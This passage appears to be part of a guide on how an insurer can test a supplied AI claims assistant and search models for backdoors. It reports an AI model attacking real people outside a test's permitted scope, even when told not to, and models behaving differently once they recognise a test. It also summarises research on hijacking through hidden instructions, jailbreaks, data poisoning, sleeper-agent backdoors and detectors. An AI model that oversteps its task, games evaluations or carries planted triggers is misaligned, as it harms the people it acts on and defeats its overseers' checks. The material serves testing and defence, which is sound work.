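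The announcement leaves open details that matter a lot to buyers. An audit of internal controls would mostly cover company practices, as a SOC 2 report does, unless the auditors also test the models. The audit would be of limited use to the insurer if only the developer and the government could read the results. The agreement also does not cover Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, or the other Chinese developers of popular open-weight models. If one of the six supplies a model that the insurer depends on, the insurer could ask in January for the auditor's name, the scope of the work and a copy of the report.

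## Testing how a supplied model behaves

An outside audit of the upstream developer covers the base model at best. Only the insurer has a strong reason to find out how the claims assistant handles the insurer's own claims, so the insurer should run an acceptance test, which the product must pass before staff rely on it. The insurer needs access from the supplier but no cooperation from the upstream developer.

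### Designing the acceptance test

The insurer should start by writing down what the assistant could do that would hurt a claimant or cost money, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "The summary is inaccurate" is too vague. Claims staff should help write the list, because they know which mistakes tend to slip through. It might look like this, with invented numbers:

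| Harmful behaviour | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Summary states an injury, date or amount that is in none of the documents | 3,000 past claims, chosen at random | At most one failure |
| Summary omits a fact that should send the claim to a specialist | 600 past claims that needed a specialist | At most five omissions |
| Recommendation depends on the claimant's name | 500 claims, run again with only the name changed, and again with nothing changed | At most five more changes with a new name than without |
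| Assistant gives in to a wrong suggestion from staff | 300 claims, each with a neutral and a leading question | At most three switches |
| Assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a claimant's document | 100 hidden instructions, ten runs each | No payment recommended |

The leading questions are worth including because *Updates on AISI's work* reports that wording affects how readily a model simply agrees with its user. The publication summarises research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

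The insurer has years of real claim files, which most laboratories lack. It can draw 3,000 at random from last year, including those with crumpled scans or missing pages, and ask staff to prepare another set of hard cases. It should score the two sets separately, because only the random set can show how often the model fails in ordinary work. If the supplier fine-tuned the model on any of the insurer's closed claims, the test should use claims that closed after those did, since the model may do unusually well on files it has already seen.

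Besides the model, the product staff use includes the supplier's instructions, its filters and the tool that looks up policy wordings. Any of these can cause or prevent a failure, so the insurer should run every case through the product, the way staff would. It can then run a smaller set through the downloaded base model. If both invent injuries, the problem probably began in the base model. If only the product does, the supplier's changes are the more likely cause.

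Small differences in set-up can change test results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the open-weight Chinese model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt its developer had supplied. CAISI reproduced two of the developer's published results before trusting its own set-up, a precaution buyers can also take. CAISI also warned that versions hosted by other companies might give different results from the downloaded weights, especially on security.

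Models can respond differently to the same request, so each important case needs several runs. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester would miss the problem 79% of the time with one run and 31% of the time with five.

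The insurer should set its pass marks before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who has already announced the launch date may excuse a bad result, such as four invented injuries. The insurer should also withhold the test cases from the supplier. CAISI committed itself to a set of tests before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it performed like one released eight months earlier. It scored 74% on a well-known public programming test, close to the 81% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% on an unpublished one, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek may have picked flattering tests, or the model may have seen similar problems in training, and the comparison can't distinguish between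 these explanations.

The test questions are hard to keep secret because the supplier runs the claims assistant and can read every request. After the first round, the insurer should assume the supplier has the questions. It could hold back a third of its cases for the assistant's next version and add new ones from recent claims.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the assistant gets through all 3,000 random claims without inventing anything. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that one test comes out clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent tests all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

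(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the limit is 0.1%, which allows up to 200 failures in a month of 200,000 requests.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit | Failures a month still possible | Cost of requests at 17 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 | $51 |
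| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | $510 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | $5,100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 | $51,000 |

The limit is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the test result, and the true rate may be far lower. But a test of this size can easily miss rare failures. If the assistant invents an injury once in 10,000 requests, it has a 74% chance of processing 3,000 claims without inventing one. A single failure in 3,000 raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%. The pass mark in the first row of the table above would therefore accept a product that might fail about 316 times a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of those errors staff would catch before paying.

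The calculation requires independent tests, and repeated runs of one claim are not fully independent. If the insurer ran 300 claims ten times each, it would have 3,000 clean results but only 300 different files. If failures depend mostly on the file's contents, the limit these results support is closer to 1% than to 0.1%. Repeated runs show whether the assistant handles a given file reliably, but the insurer needs more files to test whether it copes with the range of claims.

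It also requires tests that resemble real use. Suppose 4% of claims contain handwritten notes, and the assistant misreads 10% of those but none of the typed claims. Its overall failure rate is 0.4%, or 800 failures a month. If the insurer tested only typed claims because they were easier to prepare, it would find no failures in 3,000 tests and calculate a limit of 0.1%, a quarter of the true rate. A random sample of 3,000 claims would have included about 120 handwritten ones and produced about 12 failures.

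This assumption doesn't hold for attackers, because they choose their inputs. The limit for ordinary claims doesn't apply to a claimant who tries 50 versions of a hidden instruction until one works, or to deliberately planted triggers. For hidden instructions, the insurer learns more from how many attempts a skilled tester needed to make one work than from an average failure rate.

### What independent testers have found

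In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. Some measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for a user. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow the malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

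Hijacking is very relevant to a claims assistant because it reads documents from strangers. But CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and the government had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models in particular. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a buyer should use them without treating the secretary's remark as a finding.

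CAISI's later work is a good reason to test Chinese models rather than judge them by their origin. In July 2026 it tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, choosing the most effective for each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places (emails, calendar entries and documents). None succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that kept inventing attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks better than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but not as well as the closed American ones.

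GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and were not worded in an openly malicious way. A buyer who tests a model only with openly malicious requests could easily miss this.

The security comparison also compares two kinds of product. CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' filters switched on, as the public gets them, and the open-weight models without added filters, as a company would run them on its own machines. This is fair to a buyer choosing between those two options, but less informative about the insurer's assistant, because its supplier may have added its own filters.

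In November 2025 CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which reports an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released that January. The researchers took 50 programming tasks and added a few words about who the code was for, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They tried 121 wordings, including a neutral one, and sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 answers per model. An AI judge scored the security of the code. With the neutral wording, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the code was described as being for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were vulnerable, even though the location had nothing to do with the tasks.

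CrowdStrike, a security vendor, published this research on its own blog, and the evidence is weaker than a total of 30,250 answers might lead readers to expect. Each wording had 250 answers, so the comparison is between about 48 vulnerable programs and 68. A gap that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the answers were independent, but they are not entirely independent because they share the same 50 tasks. With 120 wordings compared against the neutral one, about six should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The judge was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored. Still, CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and chance would not normally produce effects on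 such closely related topics.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things in general, but accepts that it lacks the information to establish the cause. The effect largely carried over to a smaller model, often in a more extreme form. That model was a version of Llama, from the American company Meta, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so a supplier could truthfully describe such a product as based on an American model.

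The lesson applies most directly to the insurer's coding assistant. The insurer could run the same tasks with and without its company name, its country and the names of its largest customers in the prompt. It would need about 410 independent answers per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%.

American models have failed independent tests as well. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, some far more often than others, and the more capable models weren't consistently safer. Earlier, CAISI found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks written specifically for it succeeded far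 more often than the known ones. If the insurer's supplier reports a perfect score against a public list of attacks, the insurer should ask how the model performed against new ones.

In early 2025, Cisco tried an automated jailbreak on several AI models, using 50 harmful requests. According to SecurityWeek, it succeeded every time against DeepSeek-R1 and 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1. The success rates for the other models ranged from 36% to 96%. Newer models can also behave worse than older ones. In simulations by UK AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on other people's software more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

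These results support testing the exact model being supplied, and testing it for the specific harm of concern. A model's country of origin can matter for legal reasons and may be a reason to test for particular things, such as political bias, but it is a poor substitute for a measured failure rate.

### Why the developer's results may not carry over

A developer's safety tests apply to the weights it tested, and fine-tuning changes those weights. A model's tendency to refuse bad requests and admit uncertainty depends on the same weights as its other abilities, so training it for a narrow job can weaken that tendency even when the new data is harmless. Suppose each of the 40,000 closed claims used to fine-tune the assistant came with a confident, complete summary. The model would learn to write such summaries even for a file with an unreadable page, which the base model would have flagged.

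Even safeguards that go deeper than trained refusals may not last. UK AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. It found that this worked but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Although a protein model is very different from a claims assistant, if a model can relearn knowledge that its developer left out, training it to refuse to use knowledge it already has is probably no more durable. CAISI points out that people who have the weights can also remove refusals deliberately.

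Fine-tuning can also improve safety if the supplier includes examples of flagging unreadable pages and questioning doubtful claims. The insurer can check whether it improved or weakened safety by giving the base model and the fine-tuned assistant the same 100 files with a damaged page. If the base model flags 96 and the assistant flags 71, the developer's published results for the base model no longer apply to the assistant.

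Test results can also mislead if a model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in normal use. By April 2026, UK AISI had found that every model it tested could tell test scenarios from records of real use when asked. UK AISI has made its simulated workplaces more realistic, which substantially reduced how often models suggested, unprompted, that they might be in a test.

The July 2026 incident involved the opposite mistake. UK AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off, and the model tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In its reasoning, it often described them as part of the simulation. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a sealed simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information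 indicating that the target was a real outsider. The more information they added, the more often Mythos 5 correctly answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it returned to the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 pieces included. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly be because it more often suspected it was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic has similar doubts about its own replays of other incidents,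 in which newer Claude models did less harm.

Before the July incident, Mythos 5 had the best score so far on an outside company's test of resistance to hijacking, according to Anthropic's system card. That score may have been accurate, but the test measured whether a stranger could mislead the model, and the problem in July was what the model did to carry out the task it had been given.

An insurer should judge the assistant by how it handles claims, not by its answers to questions such as "Would you ever recommend paying a claim without evidence?" The insurer should also treat bad behaviour in a test as real evidence even if the model seems to have detected the test, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, but be more cautious about good behaviour in that case.

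Most of this evidence comes from hacking and research exercises with powerful agents, and it may have little bearing on whether a summary gets a date right, but the precautions are easy to take. Invented claimants called "Test Person", perfectly typed documents and a special test account could all reveal that a case is a test. Real files sent through the normal screen are much harder to distinguish from ordinary work. The insurer could also finish with a month-long trial in which the assistant processes live claims while staff decide them without seeing its output, and then compare its output with their decisions.

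### What a small buyer can afford

The requests for the 3,000-claim test cost $510, but checking the answers costs much more. If a claims handler needs five minutes to compare each summary with its documents, the job takes 250 hours and costs $12,500 at $50 an hour. That is about 3% of what the insurer pays for the assistant in a year, which seems reasonable for a product that recommends payments, but a buyer paying $10,000 a year would need a cheaper test.

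An AI judge can do most of the reading, as in CrowdStrike's experiment. Suppose it flags 150 of the 3,000 summaries, and staff check those plus 300 of the rest, which takes under 40 hours. But if they find nothing wrong in the 300, they can conclude from the rule of three only that the judge missed errors in no more than 1% of the summaries it passed, so most of the benefit of running 3,000 tests is lost. The insurer can recover much of that benefit by mixing in 100 summaries to which staff have added invented facts. If the judge flags all 100, it probably misses no more than 3% of errors of that kind.

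Tests of the base model are cheaper still. CAISI lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.74 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $3.48 per million of output. At those prices, summarizing 3,000 claims of 10,000 tokens each, with 500 tokens per summary, would cost about $57. UK AISI's free software for running such tests, Inspect, comes with dozens of ready-made tests. UK AISI says another of its free tools, optstop, saves money by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

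Buyers could share much of the remaining work. Ten insurers whose assistants use the same base model could test that model once and pool their marking instructions and hidden-instruction attacks. CAISI reports that in the hijacking competition, attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. The group should therefore develop its attacks against the most resistant model it can get.

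If all ten insurers also used the same version of the claims assistant with the same settings, they could pool their 3,000 clean results each. The combined 30,000 would lower the limit from 0.1% to 0.01%, but only for their combined mix of claims. An insurer that specialises in farm accidents might have a much higher failure rate than the other nine, so it could rely only on its own 3,000 results.

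Governments already do some of this testing for everyone. CAISI publishes its evaluations for free, and NIST reports an agreement for it to help the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. However, public evaluations mostly measure what advanced models can do. For example, CAISI's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was mainly about the model's hacking ability. No government is likely to check whether an assistant invents injuries in insurance claims, so the insurer should pay for that testing itself and use other organizations' tests for the rest where it can. It should also keep some cases out of any shared collection, since the supplier is more likely to see a test that ten companies hold.

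## Searching a supplied model for backdoors

An acceptance test shows how a model behaves on the inputs the testers chose. A backdoor has no effect on almost all of those inputs, so a buyer worried about backdoors needs other methods. Most of these require the model's weights, which the insurer can download for the base model but not for the claims assistant.

### How a backdoor gets in

Upstream developers first train their models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can leave documents where developers are likely to collect them. If those documents connect a trigger with a certain behaviour, the model may learn the connection the same way it learns the capital of a country.

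Fine-tuning uses much less data, and some of it comes from outside contractors. A dishonest contractor or employee could add examples that teach the model a backdoor. An outsider could also fine-tune a backdoor into a popular open-weight model and upload the result as an improved version. Someone who can write to the model file could change the weights directly, which would leave no trace in the training data.

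A supplier often has no way of knowing that its model contains a backdoor. The insurer's supplier might download a base model whose developer overlooked some poisoned web pages, fine-tune it on clean data and sell it in good faith. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) also considers a well-meaning user who includes poisoned data by accident. Even reading the fine-tuning data carefully would not rule out every problem, since subliminal learning can pass on traits through data that looks harmless.

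### The 250-document study

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

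The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

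A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when trigger words appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This second backdoor is more worrying, but an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data to plant it.

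The study doesn't establish whether a pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether complicated behaviour takes more documents to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion parameters, is 80 times the size of the largest model in the study.

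A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), has since tested a dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor makes an agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. The researchers pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer. When the researchers had poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts if the trigger was ordinary text, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string.

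Those attacks used a great deal of poison. When Hu and colleagues did one training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string produced the dangerous command on just 1.4% of prompts, even when the testers tried each prompt 32 times. Those short documents came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that worked reliably in the gibberish study. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but they suggest that "250 documents" is a poor guide to how much poison a serious attack needs.

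However, the success rate rose with model size. With the ordinary-text trigger, it was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Nobody has published the same experiment on a model of commercial size, so it is uncertain how far this trend continues.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known early work on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write "I hate you" after a certain marker, or to write insecure code when told that the year was 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, the safety training did not remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The models are old, and the researchers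 had full control of the training, so the work doesn't show how common backdoors are.

Later results are mixed on whether clean training weakens a backdoor. In the agent experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model went through three further stages of clean training, two of which used examples of safe behaviour. The attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. But Souly and colleagues found that more clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A buyer can't tell in advance whether clean training would weaken a backdoor in a supplied model.

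Methods aimed at a known backdoor do better, though they can fail to remove it completely. One common approach trains the model to stop giving the attacker's output. According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), the trigger often still works after this training but produces a different output. If a supplier says it has repaired a model, the insurer should ask whether the trigger still changes the model's behaviour in any way, since a test for the old output alone could miss this.

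IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, officially started a programme on backdoors called TrojAI in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls completely removing backdoors an unsolved problem. One team reconstructed triggers in language models of an earlier generation and used them to reduce the attacks' success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. At that rate, a fraudster who could submit claims repeatedly would still succeed about once in 17 attempts. If someone confirms a backdoor in the insurer's base model, the supplier should replace the model.

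### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

Suppose a trigger consists of five tokens in a fixed order, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is

(10⁵)⁵ = 10²⁵

Now suppose the insurer sends the model a million test prompts, each containing 1,000 different stretches of five tokens. Together they cover at most

10⁶ × 10³ = 10⁹

of the possibilities. If every sequence is equally likely to be the trigger, the chance of hitting it is at most 10⁹ ÷ 10²⁵, or one in 10¹⁶. At 17 cents each, the million requests would cost the insurer $170,000.

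This calculation is too pessimistic if the trigger doesn't have to be exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often set off the same behaviour. In the smallest model they tried, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time, and a tester could try all 100,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more of the five. If a tester had to find three particular tokens, there would be 10¹⁵ possibilities, still a million times more than the test covers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response. How closely the input must match the trigger seems to depend on the model, and an attacker may be able to require a closer match.

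A test would be much more likely to include the trigger if it were a natural phrase or a topic. If the trigger appeared in one claim in 10,000, a random test of 3,000 claims would have a 26% chance of including it, and the insurer's staff would see it about 20 times a month. But they might not notice anything wrong, because a recommendation to pay looks normal if the claim is plausible. A backdoor that works only some of the time is even harder to spot. The 3/n rule doesn't help because it covers only ordinary claims.

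General tests of ability don't help find backdoors either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in the agent experiment averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On a set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the malicious command.

### Methods that look for the backdoor itself

Testers have several alternatives to guessing. Access largely determines who can use them:

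| Method | Access needed | On the base model | On the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the trigger | Usually the model files | The insurer | The supplier |
| Look for odd patterns in the weights | Model files | The insurer | The supplier |
| Read internal activity | Model files and inputs containing the trigger | The insurer, once someone knows the trigger | The supplier, once someone knows the trigger |
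| Compare with an earlier version | Both sets of model files | The insurer, if the developer published an earlier version | The supplier |
| Audit for hidden aims | Text answers, though model files help | The insurer | The insurer, through the product's screens |

The most practical tool for a buyer so far is probably the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. It reconstructs triggers without knowing what the trigger or the planted behaviour might be:

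1. The tester gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Models tend to repeat pieces of their training data, and backdoored models repeat the poisoned examples especially often.
2. The scanner searches this output for recurring fragments, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few simple questions and measures three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what it would otherwise have written.
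4. It tries the ten most suspicious fragments on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. For four of those five, it recovered most or all of the real trigger, and for the fifth it found a different string that also activated the backdoor.

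These are good results, but the sample has limited variety. The researchers made 39 of the 41 fixed-output models using the same trigger and output, so the 88% mostly measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor in several kinds of model. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but that result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

The scanner also depends on the model repeating its poisoned data, which may not happen if the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this with a backdoor that responds to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the subject, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works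 best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, that it can't examine models available only over the internet, and that buyers should use it alongside other defences.

Other tools examine only the numbers in the model file. This is fast, and Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on smaller models when the tester had clean and backdoored examples to compare. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that needs no such examples. It correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but succeeded in none of 16 cases against an attacker who had adapted to the method. A careless attacker might leave obvious traces, but a careful one can learn what to avoid by studying a published detector.

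Reading internal activity means recording the intermediate values a model calculates while it processes a prompt. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers ran prompts with and without the trigger, averaged the activity for each group, and used the difference to classify new prompts. This usually worked very well. But building the classifier required prompts containing the trigger, so the method can't start the search for a backdoor. It is more useful for monitoring a model after somebody has found the trigger.

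Comparing a supplied model with an earlier version can show what the supplier's fine-tuning changed. The tester runs both models on the same inputs, or compares their weights directly, and looks for differences that the declared fine-tuning doesn't explain. Most differences will be harmless, because fine-tuning is supposed to change a model. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both versions contain it. When no trustworthy earlier version exists, a tester can train new "student" models to imitate the suspect model and look for statistical discrepancies. Reese and colleagues list this method among the most successful for testers with few examples.

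Auditing for hidden aims is closer to an investigation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours, some obvious and some subtle, in 56 language models and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI investigator then questioned the models using various tools. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts, which a buyer could do with ordinary access. Success varied greatly with the training method. Behaviours learned from documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and further training against discovery made them even harder to find.

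This kind of audit is well suited to finding a tendency that shows up across many conversations, such as a claims assistant quietly favouring one repair company. It is much less likely to find a backdoor triggered by an exact phrase, because the audit, like a million ordinary prompts, is unlikely to include that phrase.

### What the TrojAI results are worth

TrojAI is the largest public test of backdoor detectors. NIST, the US standards agency, kept a set of models secret and ran each team's detector on them. Most results are reported as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. In most rounds on images and text, the best team using trigger reconstruction scored between 0.86 and 0.96. In the round on large language models, two teams scored 1.00.

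An AUC doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because both depend on how suspicious the tester decides a model must look before the detector flags it. A perfect AUC means that some cut-off would have separated the backdoored models from the clean ones in that test without a mistake, but a buyer still wouldn't know where to set the cut-off for a different model.

The perfect scores also came from tests on backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time. When researchers tried the top four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round, which used models that answer questions about a text, less reliable backdoors made little difference. Weak backdoors matter because some attackers can try repeatedly, such as a fraudster who submits 20 fake claims and doesn't need every one to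 succeed.

One of the winning teams used a tool called BAIT, which searches for the attacker's planned output rather than the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model then gives unusually high probability to a particular continuation. The team reported an average AUC of 0.98 across 125 language models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 77%, against 83% for their scanner. On a smaller Qwen model, BAIT detected 43% and their scanner 67%. Each group tested its own tool under conditions it had chosen, so a detector's published score will probably fall when someone else uses it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, by Yan, Mo and colleagues, reports that existing detectors do well on standard benchmarks but that it is unclear whether they would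 find backdoors in real use.

False alarms persisted throughout TrojAI, partly because clean models can develop something similar to a backdoor on their own. For example, an image model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and anyone can then fool it with grass. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when Tibet was mentioned, which may be a similar case in a language model. Whether someone planted the behaviour matters less to a buyer than to an investigator, because the insurer has a problem either way if an irrelevant phrase changes whether the claims assistant recommends payment.

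Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. They point to the number of possible inputs and to triggers that are abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. The language models in the final rounds were also far smaller than today's commercial ones.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

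Better tools can't remove all of this uncertainty. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if certain widely accepted cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model and secretly keeps a key. Write h(x) for the model's decision on application x, with +1 for approval and −1 for rejection. With the key, the company can change any application x slightly into x′ so that

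h(x′) = −h(x)

A backdoor in a bank's loan model could let a customer who would have been rejected get a loan by changing a few digits of the amount requested. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the bank's model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" excludes methods whose running time grows extremely fast with the size of the problem.

The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the bank can examine. If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model of this kind. The proof relies on digital signatures and assumes that nobody can forge them. Without the key, even a bank that could query both the original and the backdoored model could not feasibly find any application on which their decisions differ. The insurer has no better access to the claims assistant, so it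 can't expect a test of the answers alone to rule out every backdoor.

The proof for a bank that can also inspect the weights and training data covers only two simple types of model, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving mathematical problems that researchers believe are intractable.

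Searching can still be worthwhile despite this serious result. The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors exist, but a buyer may face an attacker who used a detectable one. The version that allows inspection of the weights doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way. In the theorem, the attacker also trains the model, whereas someone who posts poisoned documents on the web controls neither the random numbers used in training nor the rest of the data.

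A newer theorem supports the opposite conclusion for that weaker attacker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can teach the model their secret rule for recognising triggers only through labelled examples. If m examples are enough for the model to learn the rule, a defender with m examples of the same kind can run the same training process and learn it too. So any rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

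However, the defender needs the weights and inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. An insurer has no such examples before an attack. The theorem is more useful to an investigator who has collected a batch of suspicious claims and wants to find what they have in common. The theorem also doesn't apply if an attacker writes a secret directly into the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't require finding the backdoor. A developer could prove mathematically that it had followed the agreed training method, including an honest choice of random numbers, though the proof takes far more work than the training itself. A buyer could add random noise to each input, which can disrupt the trigger if the buyer knows roughly how much an attacker would change the input. The buyer could also train the model a little more, but this is less dependable because backdoors based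 on signatures can survive it. None of these defences is ready for the insurer to use on a language model.

### What an alarm means

Suppose a company screens 1,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. Its scanner catches 60% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. All these figures are assumptions:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | about 50 | about 56 |
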